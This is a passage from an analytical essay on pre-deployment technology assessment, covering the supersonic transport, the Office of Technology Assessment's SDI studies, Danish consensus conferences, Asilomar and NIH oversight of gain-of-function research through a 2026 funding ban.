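Much of the change over the following year was in public attention. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman credits the citizens' movement and considers the sonic boom the key to its victory. William Shurcliff, an administrator at Harvard and MIT's electron accelerator, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. He ran it in his spare time and sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies.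 In the 1970 elections, environmentalists made the aircraft an issue in many states. The project's chief supporters in the Senate came from Washington State, Boeing's home, and chaired committees through which they could do other senators favours. An aide to one of them said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues do not work on an issue that has the whole country's attention.

The campaign relied heavily on experts, so it is hard to treat the two as rival causes. One activist thought a ninety-minute conversation with Garwin did the most to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre against the aircraft. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on transport policy as a White House fellow, supplied the comparison with the 747's fuel use.

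Cost probably decided more votes than the environment did. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities for the money, although environmental objections had drawn attention to the project. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. McNamara's committee had also warned in 1965 that the sonic boom might confine the aircraft to routes over water, which would greatly reduce the airlines' profits.

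*The Space Shuttle Decision* places the close votes of 1971 in the context of a recession that hit the commercial side of the aerospace industry hardest. The industry's weakness left it poorly placed to take on a risky new aircraft, but it also gave members of Congress a reason to protect jobs. When the House revived the project in May, after Boeing's layoffs, Nixon appealed to the plight of thousands of workers. Others suspected that the SST had become an expensive form of welfare for aerospace companies.

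The votes were so close that several of these causes may each have been necessary. The House vote of 18 March would have gone the other way if seven members had changed sides, and the Senate vote that followed would have if three senators had. TIME's *How the SST Died* describes Nixon telephoning a wavering senator while Vice President Spiro Agnew waited to break a tie. The timing suggests that the campaign made Congress look closely at the project, and that enough members then voted to end it because its economics were poor.

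### What holding back cost

In 1970 the Department of Transportation predicted that the US balance of payments would be $72 billion worse by 1990 if the country did not build the SST. Most of that predicted loss depended on strong sales of foreign supersonic airliners, which did not sell well.

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service from 1976, seven each with Air France and British Airways. Orders had once exceeded 100. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*, both governments paid large subsidies, and the airlines paid far less than the list price for some of the aircraft. British Airways made money on its flights, but Air France did not. An airline could profit from flying Concorde even though taxpayers would never recover what they had spent on developing it. Both airlines retired the plane in 2003.

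The Soviet Union built 16 or 17 Tupolev Tu-144s. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and an improved version crashed in 1978. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights.

Boeing's supporters could point to more than 120 orders, but Concorde's record shows that such orders guaranteed little, and Boeing's design was heavier and had yet to fly. Cancelling the program still did some harm, since workers lost their jobs and the nearly $1 billion already spent was gone. The National Archives also argues that building Concorde taught European companies to work together and pointed the way to Airbus, which suggests that a commercial failure can still strengthen a rival. But none of this comes close to the loss of leadership that Halaby and Nixon feared.

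The reviewers of 1969 had seen part of the reason, which was that Concorde shared the American design's problems with noise and running costs. A rival who built a supersonic airliner would not necessarily gain anything. Truman's advisers could not say the same of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which would threaten the United States however much it cost to build. A foreign airliner could only take sales from American manufacturers, and the American government could decide whether it flew at supersonic speed over American territory.

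### The ban on flying supersonic over land

The FAA used that power in 1973, when it banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban outlasted Concorde, but interest in the technology returned several times. In 1978 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether a second generation of supersonic airliners justified more federal research money. The office, which Congress had created in 1972 after disputes like the one over the SST, answered in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980).

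In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed replacing it with a noise limit (Maharishi 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The administration wants the new limit by mid-2027 (King 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA is testing an aircraft that produces a quiet "sonic thump" instead of a boom (Rowe 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

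A noise limit would let manufacturers return to building supersonic airliners if they can solve the problem of sonic booms, which Oklahoma City residents complained about in 1964. Smyth's point about reversibility holds better here than it did for the hydrogen bomb, because the 1971 refusal left the United States free to try again with better engineering.

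## Parliamentary technology assessment offices since 1972

When Congress voted on the supersonic airliner, much of its information came from the agency promoting the aircraft. Members had worried about this kind of dependence for years. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*). In October 1972 Congress created its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The law described OTA's findings as one factor for Congress to consider, and OTA could not approve or stop anything itself.

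### How the American office worked

Twelve members of Congress sat on the board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), six from each chamber, with equal numbers from the two parties. The director also sat on the board but had no vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Committee chairs could request studies, either for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not. The board approved each report for release but did not have to agree with it, as OTA noted at the front of its publications.

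In its last decade OTA had at most 143 permanent employees and relied heavily on contractors and outside advisers. Contractors wrote the early reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, so OTA's employees took over the writing. Peter Blair, a former assistant director interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, recalls that OTA put enormous effort into one-page summaries that a senator might read. The annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. OTA produced about 750 publications in total, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. A full assessment could take 18 months or more.

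OTA's first assessment recommended a policy. Its managers apparently came to see this as a mistake, since later assessments described the options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. Blair says OTA wanted to stay out of the part of a debate that depends on values. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the more practical reason that many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and instead want an account of the pros and cons that they can trust.

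OTA's aim of giving early warning conflicted with the committees' power over its work. Its second director, Russell Peterson, listed priorities for longer-term studies. Many of the board's members chaired committees themselves, and they decided that the list would take staff away from the studies they wanted done now. Peterson's successor, Jack Gibbons, settled for a compromise. OTA did sometimes anticipate events. In the 1980s it studied whether the electricity system would break down if Congress opened it to competition, and found that it would not if the change was made carefully. Blair, who ran the energy programme, says Congress benefited enormously from this study. But a committee usually had to be interested in a technology before OTA could assess it, so the office was unlikely to examine one that nobody in Congress had noticed.

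### Three studies of missile defence

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was an exception because Congress was paying for research on weapons that did not yet exist. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, with the eventual aim of eliminating the threat they posed. The decision to develop and deploy a system was still years away, so an assessment could in principle inform it.

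In 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter judged a near-perfect defence too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. Experts from the SDI programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the paper's accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts review it, and they praised it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused some OTA staff of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis, and thought the risk of bias was greatest in papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Heritage otherwise thought well of OTA, and in the same publication praised its quality control as equal to that of the other congressional agencies.

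A full report followed in 1985 and concluded that the United States could not guarantee its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. OTA later admitted that the report had offered limited technical detail, because the programme was new and had no specific design to examine. This was another instance of the Collingridge dilemma, and waiting helped, because by 1987 the organisation running SDI had a first-phase design that OTA could study.

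Congress had ordered the third study in a spending law for 1986, asking whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack. In an accompanying report, it asked specifically about software. The advisory panel included Richard Garwin, whose review of the supersonic airliner had been kept secret by Nixon, but also people from weapons laboratories and defence contractors. SDI's chief scientist attended as an observer.

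The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined a plan with three phases. In the first, small rockets carried by satellites would hit Soviet missiles as they rose, and ground-based rockets would intercept warheads before they re-entered the atmosphere. On optimistic assumptions, the United States could deploy this first phase between 1995 and 2000. It might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads in a Soviet attack. The United States would soon need the later phases to keep up with better Soviet missiles. Those phases included beam weapons, and establishing whether these were feasible would take several more years of research. Soviet anti-satellite weapons could badly degrade the first two phases, and might even prevent the United States from deploying the satellites.

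The software finding attracted the most attention. OTA reasoned that large software systems, such as the one running the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. Missile defence software could not be improved this way, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war and would presumably be its last. It would also have to control untried technology and keep changing as Soviet weapons changed. OTA therefore saw a significant probability, meaning one "large enough to take seriously", of a catastrophic failure in that first use. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance.

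SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible and that the military had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence, without testing them completely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the claim that such software was infeasible among "incorrect assertions". Aegis is a useful precedent for deploying without a full test, but OTA considered it too different from a full missile defence to serve as a model for the software. OTA's argument was also more modest than its critics implied, since it was mainly that nobody could be confident in any estimate of the software's dependability.

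Some press coverage was less cautious than the report. In April 1988, before the report came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The newspaper's June brief, *The World* (1988), was closer to the report and described failure as a possibility.

OTA offered Congress five options. It could accept the three-phase plan and decide on the first phase in the early 1990s, or immediately start developing whatever was available. It could wait until research had shown that the later phases would work. It could return to the smaller research programme that existed before SDI, or do so with a new emphasis on defending American missile bases. OTA recommended none of them. It said that a rational supporter of committing early to the first phase would have to believe that researchers would solve the remaining problems,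 accept a defence that got worse as Soviet weapons improved, or expect the Soviets to cooperate in reducing their missiles.

OTA also found that SDI's planners assumed American technology would stay ahead, and had not seriously studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union had similar defences in space. Each side might then have a strong reason to attack the other's satellites first.

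The Pentagon delayed and cut the public version of OTA's report on SDI. OTA gave Congress a classified report at the end of August 1987, but agreeing on a public version took until the following spring. SDI staff helped with the revision and agreed that it contained nothing secret. The Defense Department still refused to clear the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures and the system's survival. OTA printed the chapters' tables of contents, summarised their conclusions elsewhere in the report, and complained in the preface that the refusal "stifles rational public debate".

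Any effect on funding is hard to trace. SDI was spending about $4 billion a year when the study came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*, and its planned experiments needed much more than Congress had given it in its first four years. Congress was therefore limiting the programme before the 1988 report. The United States never deployed the first phase, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time a decision was due, which is enough to explain the outcome without OTA. The studies clearly did change the debate by giving SDI's opponents and supporters a detailed public document to argue about. They also made OTA enemies, including Senator Jesse Helms, who said in 1988 that it had been "obsessed" with proving SDI wrong.

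### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink Congress's bureaucracy. In 1995 Congress stopped funding OTA. It left the 1972 law in force, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

Cost is a poor explanation for OTA's abolition, since the office took up about 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican who had sat on OTA's board, proposed cutting its budget by a third and moving the rest, with most of its analysts, to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions from existing research. The House adopted a similar transfer, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that it would harm the research service, and the plan failed. Blair thinks the small size of the saving did not matter, because abolishing OTA let the new majority claim to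 have cut an entire agency.

The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that the research service and Congress's auditors could do the same work. Yet the Senate committee itself called the methods and purposes of OTA and the research service "quite different". In 2001, six years after the closure, Congress told its auditors to pilot a technology assessment. Evidently no other agency was already doing this work, though Packard may have been right that one could learn to do it.

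OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came out well after the decisions had been made. This probably lost OTA some supporters, but it probably wasn't why Congress abolished the office. Blair later spent twenty years at the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and found the problem was perhaps worse there, yet Congress did not close them.

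Perceived partisanship is harder to dismiss. Democrats had controlled the House for OTA's whole existence, so committee requests came disproportionately from them. In 1980 a reporter, Donald Lambro, had accused the office of echoing Senator Edward Kennedy, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called its staff largely "liberal Democrats". Blair, who was there, insists that the SDI studies were technical and were not the main cause of the closure. He has an interest in saying so, but the last of those studies came out seven years before the closure, which supports his account. Packard argued in 1995 that OTA should close because it duplicated work done elsewhere, although a politician might prefer that argument to an accusation of bias.

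Blair's leading explanation for why OTA closed when it did seems the best one. OTA served the committee chairs, and few other members had reason to care about it. When about a third of the membership changed at once, new chairs replaced those who had relied on OTA, and nobody powerful was left to answer the old complaints about bias and delay.

### The auditors take over

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now does this work. Its first assessment, in 2002, was on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. By 2019 it had produced 16. That year it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The House also voted $6 million to revive OTA that year, but the final law left the money out.

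GAO has an advantage over OTA because technology assessment is only a small part of its work, so ending it would be harder to present as a simple budget cut. But Congress never gave GAO a separate law for technology assessment, only instructions attached to spending bills. Blair also doubts that GAO has reproduced what made OTA's reports strong, such as peer review and access to outside experts.

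In April 2025, GAO also published an assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects, with options for policymakers. Hundreds of millions of people were already using the technology. The assessment could inform rules on energy reporting or safety practices, but it came too late to help anyone decide whether to train the models they were using.

### Denmark's lay panels and the animal experiments

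Critics also accused OTA of listening to organised interests and experts but not to ordinary citizens. Former staff disputed this, and one called it "outrageous". The Danish Board of Technology, which dates from the mid-1980s, made lay people the assessors. In its consensus conferences, a panel of 12 to 16 citizens spends two weekends preparing and then questions experts and other witnesses in public. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, the panel then writes a document that all its members can accept, without voting or bargaining.

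The first of these conferences, in 1987, was on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The parliamentary record supports only part of the usual account, which is that the Danish parliament afterwards refused to fund genetic engineering of animals. If the whole account is right, this would be one of the clearest cases of an assessment stopping research before it started.

In November 1986 the education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a biotechnology research programme worth 500 million kroner. The committee handling the proposal wrote in its report of 7 May 1987, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), that the programme could not support genetic manipulation experiments on humans or higher animals, and could fund work on higher animals only at the level of cells. Parliament approved the programme on 21 May by 103 votes to 6.

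The debate that day appears in Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987). Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, welcomed the exclusion. She said the thought of fantasy animals had terrified people at countless meetings around the country, and that the change had come about partly because there had been time for discussion. The committee's chairman said any fear that the programme would produce fabulous beasts could now be dismissed. Neither mentioned the consensus conference when discussing the exclusion.

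Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists was the member who brought up the conference, and she used it to argue against the whole programme. She said the Board of Technology had "just held" it, and that its participants disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts about it. She wanted a proper public debate before parliament spent anything, and her party voted no.

So the conference probably contributed to an existing mood rather than causing the exclusion. The committee had written down the exclusion two weeks before Bruun Olesen described the conference as recent, so the panel may have reported too late to affect it. Parliament had also been cautious before any panel met. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s and a 1986 law that virtually banned releasing genetically modified organisms. Parliament relaxed that ban in 1991.

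The refusal was also narrow, since it applied only to the money in one programme and did not forbid anyone else to fund such experiments. But it came before the work and bound the people awarding the grants. Haarder had opened and closed applications before parliament saw his proposal, and Hilden complained that researchers had applied under one set of terms and would be judged under another. Haarder thought the early start was an advantage, but promised that projects newly allowed under the changed terms would get equal treatment.

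In the same vote, Parliament strengthened the Board of Technology by giving it 3 million kroner to spend on public information and technology assessment in 1987 and 6 million in 1988. Bruun Olesen objected that the main programme had no guaranteed sum for critical research, and the committee's chairman conceded the point.

### What the European offices changed

The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences by 2011. In 1989, after a conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against irradiating food, except for dry spices. Other conferences had little visible effect. According to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), a panel of 14 asked in 1999 for strict regulation but not a ban, and there is no information on how its recommendations affected policy. Another panel returned to the question of animals in September 1992.

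Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied the conferences' effects by surveying and interviewing members of parliament and polling the public. He concluded that lay participation helps elected bodies assess technology but does not replace their own assessment. This fits the events of 1987, when members made the decision and public discussion helped them see that it mattered.

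Consensus conferences may achieve less outside Denmark. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that Denmark made its panels part of ordinary policymaking, while French officials used them as a management tool and American organisers used them for advocacy. Danish panels had an audience in parliament that was used to hearing from them, and another country would not gain such an audience just by adopting the procedure.

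The Netherlands founded its technology assessment office in 1986 and later renamed it the Rathenau Institute. Its job is to advise parliament and encourage public debate. Times Higher Education's report *Creating the citizen scientist* described lay panels as an established part of democratic debate in both Denmark and the Netherlands. This shows an effect on discussion, but not whether Dutch ministers or members of parliament decided anything differently.

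The German parliament set up its office in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the parliament's research committee chooses the subjects and receives the reports. The German office is closer to OTA in that it produces expert studies for legislators, but it has no large staff of its own that a new majority could abolish. Like OTA, it depends on committee interest for its subjects, so it can do a very early study only if members ask for one.

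For all of these offices, effects on knowledge are much easier to find than effects on decisions. Members and their staff read the reports, newspapers cover them, and opponents quote them. Showing that a report changed a decision requires knowing what legislators would have done without it. Even in the Danish case, where the refusal and the conference came within weeks of each other, comparing the dates shows only a weak link. Real influence can also be missed, because if an early study leads a minister not to propose something, there may be no vote or document to find.

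### Options without a verdict

Andy Stirling, one of the two scholars who revisited Collingridge's work, distinguishes assessment that "opens up" the range of decisions from assessment that closes it down. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009) quotes his argument that if assessors lay out the options, the choice among them is more clearly a matter of democratic accountability. Politicians then cannot claim that the experts left them no alternative. OTA laid out options in this way, at least in the format of its assessments.

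Listing options without recommending one probably helped OTA survive in ordinary years. When Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees used OTA's staff to calculate how particular provisions would affect individual states. They might have been less willing to share analysts who had already endorsed a bill. But the format gave little protection when the findings were unwelcome. OTA listed five options for SDI, including going ahead, and Helms still called its work "pernicious". Richard Sclove, who wrote a study of OTA for the Wilson Center, argues that an office that presents itself as purely objective is promising too much, because choosing what to study and by which criteria already involves value judgements.

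Making recommendations also doesn't seem to be what gets an office closed. The National Academies routinely recommend policies and are still operating three decades after OTA closed. The Danish panels made recommendations for more than twenty years before the government dissolved the Board of Technology in 2011, and a private foundation carried on its work. There are few cases to judge from, but an office's survival seems to depend more on the range of people who find it useful than on whether it makes recommendations.

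OTA probably would not have influenced more decisions by making more recommendations, either. Garwin's panel plainly told Nixon to end the supersonic airliner contracts, and he continued the program anyway. In Denmark, the committee's sentence on animals had force because it set a condition on funding that parliament was about to vote on. OTA could tie its findings to a pending decision like this only when a committee happened to be writing a bill.

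Holding back had a drawback, though, because members could find an option in the report whether they wanted to postpone a decision on SDI or proceed. OTA limited this problem by spelling out what a supporter of the first phase would have to believe. An office could do the same for any proposed technology and leave the decision to elected politicians, but they would still need to face a vote before building starts.

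## Review of dangerous biology experiments before they are funded

A research funder must approve or reject every grant application, so its reviewers always have a pending decision to inform, which the Office of Technology Assessment often lacked. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has used its grants to control two kinds of biology research. One is recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms and worried scientists in the 1970s. The other, disputed since 2011, makes viruses or bacteria spread more easily or cause worse disease, and is often called gain-of-function research.

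### The halt of July 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA that included genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had not learned microbiologists' safety habits.

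By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president asked Berg for help. Other laboratories were already requesting materials, some for the same tumour-virus work that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

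On 26 July 1974 the journal Science published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter from Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the recombinant molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might spread cancer genes among bacteria living in people. They asked for care, but not a halt, in putting animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

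The technique already existed, but most of the organisms that caused concern did not, so for those organisms the halt came before development. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine calls the halt "universally observed".

Several things made the halt easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and the inventors of the technique were among those asking for the halt. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked offending the main funder. No business depended on the experiments, since the technique had "as yet" no practical application, according to the *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the statement from the international meeting. This became less true in 1976, when Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech.

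The request also left most of the field open, and the meeting that would reconsider it was only seven months away. Scientists who waited could expect to resume their work, and they knew what had to happen first. Those who ignored the request would have gained little, because scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. This would not have deterred anyone who wanted to keep the results secret. The Fermi-Rabi pledge similarly relied on the visibility of bomb tests to reveal violations.

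### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The main question was whether to end the halt. Most participants wanted research to resume under strict rules, and almost all agreed that containment should be an essential part of each experiment's design. The Academy approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) on 20 May.

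NIH turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. Each type of experiment received two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium.

| Rating | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
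| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | A weakened strain whose safety tests on animals have confirmed |

The guidelines also banned some experiments. Researchers could not use genes from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for potent toxins, release modified organisms into the environment, or give microbes resistance to a useful drug if the microbes would not acquire it naturally. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH on the rules, and a 1978 revision allowed the director, on the committee's advice, to exempt an experiment from a ban.

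NIH had included a procedure for changing the guidelines and used it often. Within a few years, experience with the organisms suggested that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. NIH lowered the containment requirements, and in 1982 it replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review. One of the original worries was the deliberate transfer of drug resistance to bacteria. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, scientists with NIH money still needed the director's approval before doing this.

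With hindsight, the first rules were stricter than necessary. But the mistake was easy to correct, as Collingridge thought early decisions should be. Congress considered binding legislation in the 1970s but passed none, so NIH could relax the rules without waiting for a new law. Berg later argued that the early caution had helped the technology succeed by calming the public. He was hardly neutral, but the absence of a federal law is some evidence for his view.

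### What the scientists left out

The *Asilomar Conference* entry on Encyclopedia.com describes the meeting's broader implications as still controversial. Critics object that scientists turned a question about a powerful new technology into one about laboratory safety. The agenda left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things, including people. The 1974 letter supports the criticism, because Berg and colleagues discussed only the accidental spread of organisms and wanted a meeting of "involved scientists" to decide what should happen next.

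A narrow question had practical advantages. Scientists could answer it with experiments and then end the halt, whereas a halt until everyone agreed on the ethics of genetic engineering might never have ended. Weapons also had their own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was secretly building up a weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The halt did not affect that programme, and the later guidelines could not have either, because they depended on American grants.

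### The bird flu papers and the 2014 pause

In 2011 two groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, which can kill people but does not pass easily between them. Each group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Supporters thought the work could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while opponents feared that there might be an accident or that someone might copy the work to cause harm.

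The US government had helped fund the experiments, but the main argument over them came only when the papers were ready for publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, first recommended that the journals withhold details, then supported publishing revised versions in 2012. The viruses already existed by then, so blocking publication could have prevented only the spread of instructions for making them.

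Two laboratory accidents in 2014 renewed the concern, although neither involved gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. That October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects.

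The pause had a less definite end than the halt of 1974. It was meant to last until the government worked out a policy, which took until 2017. In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. It recommended that experts from several fields assess this work before anyone funded it, and asked the government to consider overseeing it regardless of who paid for it.

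The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted the review before funding, but only for proposals seeking its own funding. Under its 2017 framework, a funding agency such as NIH looked for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The agency sent these proposals to a departmental panel, which asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. The panel also had to consider whether the research was ethically justifiable, a question Asilomar had largely avoided. It then made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the research.

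### Why the panel saw so few projects

By September 2022 the panel had received three proposals, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute. Two were older projects that had been halted by the 2014 pause and resumed after review. The panel found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The total had risen to four by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers had changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding.

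The review seems to have affected the proposals that reached the panel. GAO confirmed from the grant documents that NIH added the panel's conditions to the two resumed projects. GAO's main concern was the proposals the panel never saw, since it could review only what an agency sent.

The framework did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people would read it as more likely than not, and others as certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but the institute that made all the referrals had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases.

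The definition of a potential pandemic pathogen also excluded a lot of research. A proposal from the research organisation EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses, including modified ones, never went to the panel. NIH reasoned that the viruses were not known to infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and that the experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to people. Instead, NIH made it a condition of the third year's grant that work stop if the modified viruses grew by more than a set amount. NIH may have read the framework fairly. But such a definition works least well when nobody yet knows what an organism can do, which is when an assessment before development would be most useful. In a draft report of January 2023, the biosecurity board warned that the emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead reviewers to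 overlook relevant research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

A more innocent explanation for the low number is that little research of this kind exists. CDC had received no such proposals by September 2022, and FDA had funded none. NIH supports about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the dangerous agents covered by an older policy on research with possible harmful uses, but most of that work need not involve enhancing them. The prospect of review may also lead researchers to change their proposals before anyone counts them. The NIH institute's own committee could let researchers choose between going to the panel, removing the work that raised concern and submitting a new proposal. Four referrals are too few to be reassuring, but they are not proof that dangerous projects escaped review.

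Outsiders could not check the panel's work. HHS kept its membership secret, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and GAO could not establish whether the panel had the right expertise. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the panel and its methods, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

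Even a better-informed panel would have found these experiments hard to judge. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven thought the research carried real risks, but GAO found no publication that identified an outbreak the research had definitely caused. One expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another considered a laboratory accident one of several plausible origins.

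### From the 2024 policy to the ban of July 2026

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework and two older sets of rules. It widened the definition of a worrying pathogen and made researchers and their institutions responsible for the first check. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter replacement within 120 days and a suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended funding for such research that June.

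The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). That is ten times as many as NIH had referred to the panel since 2017. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Much of this work therefore seems very different from the bird flu experiments that started the dispute.

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

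The ban applies to research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or infect new hosts, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules mostly relied on a list of regulated pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

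Research that only might have one of the outcomes goes to a single government-wide board. The policy is clearer on this than the 2017 framework because it counts outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are possible but highly unlikely. But whether research is banned or goes to the board depends on whether the risk is "substantial", which is undefined. Under a footnote, benefits to medicine should also be weighed against harm to society, which is odd because the ban was meant to settle that question.

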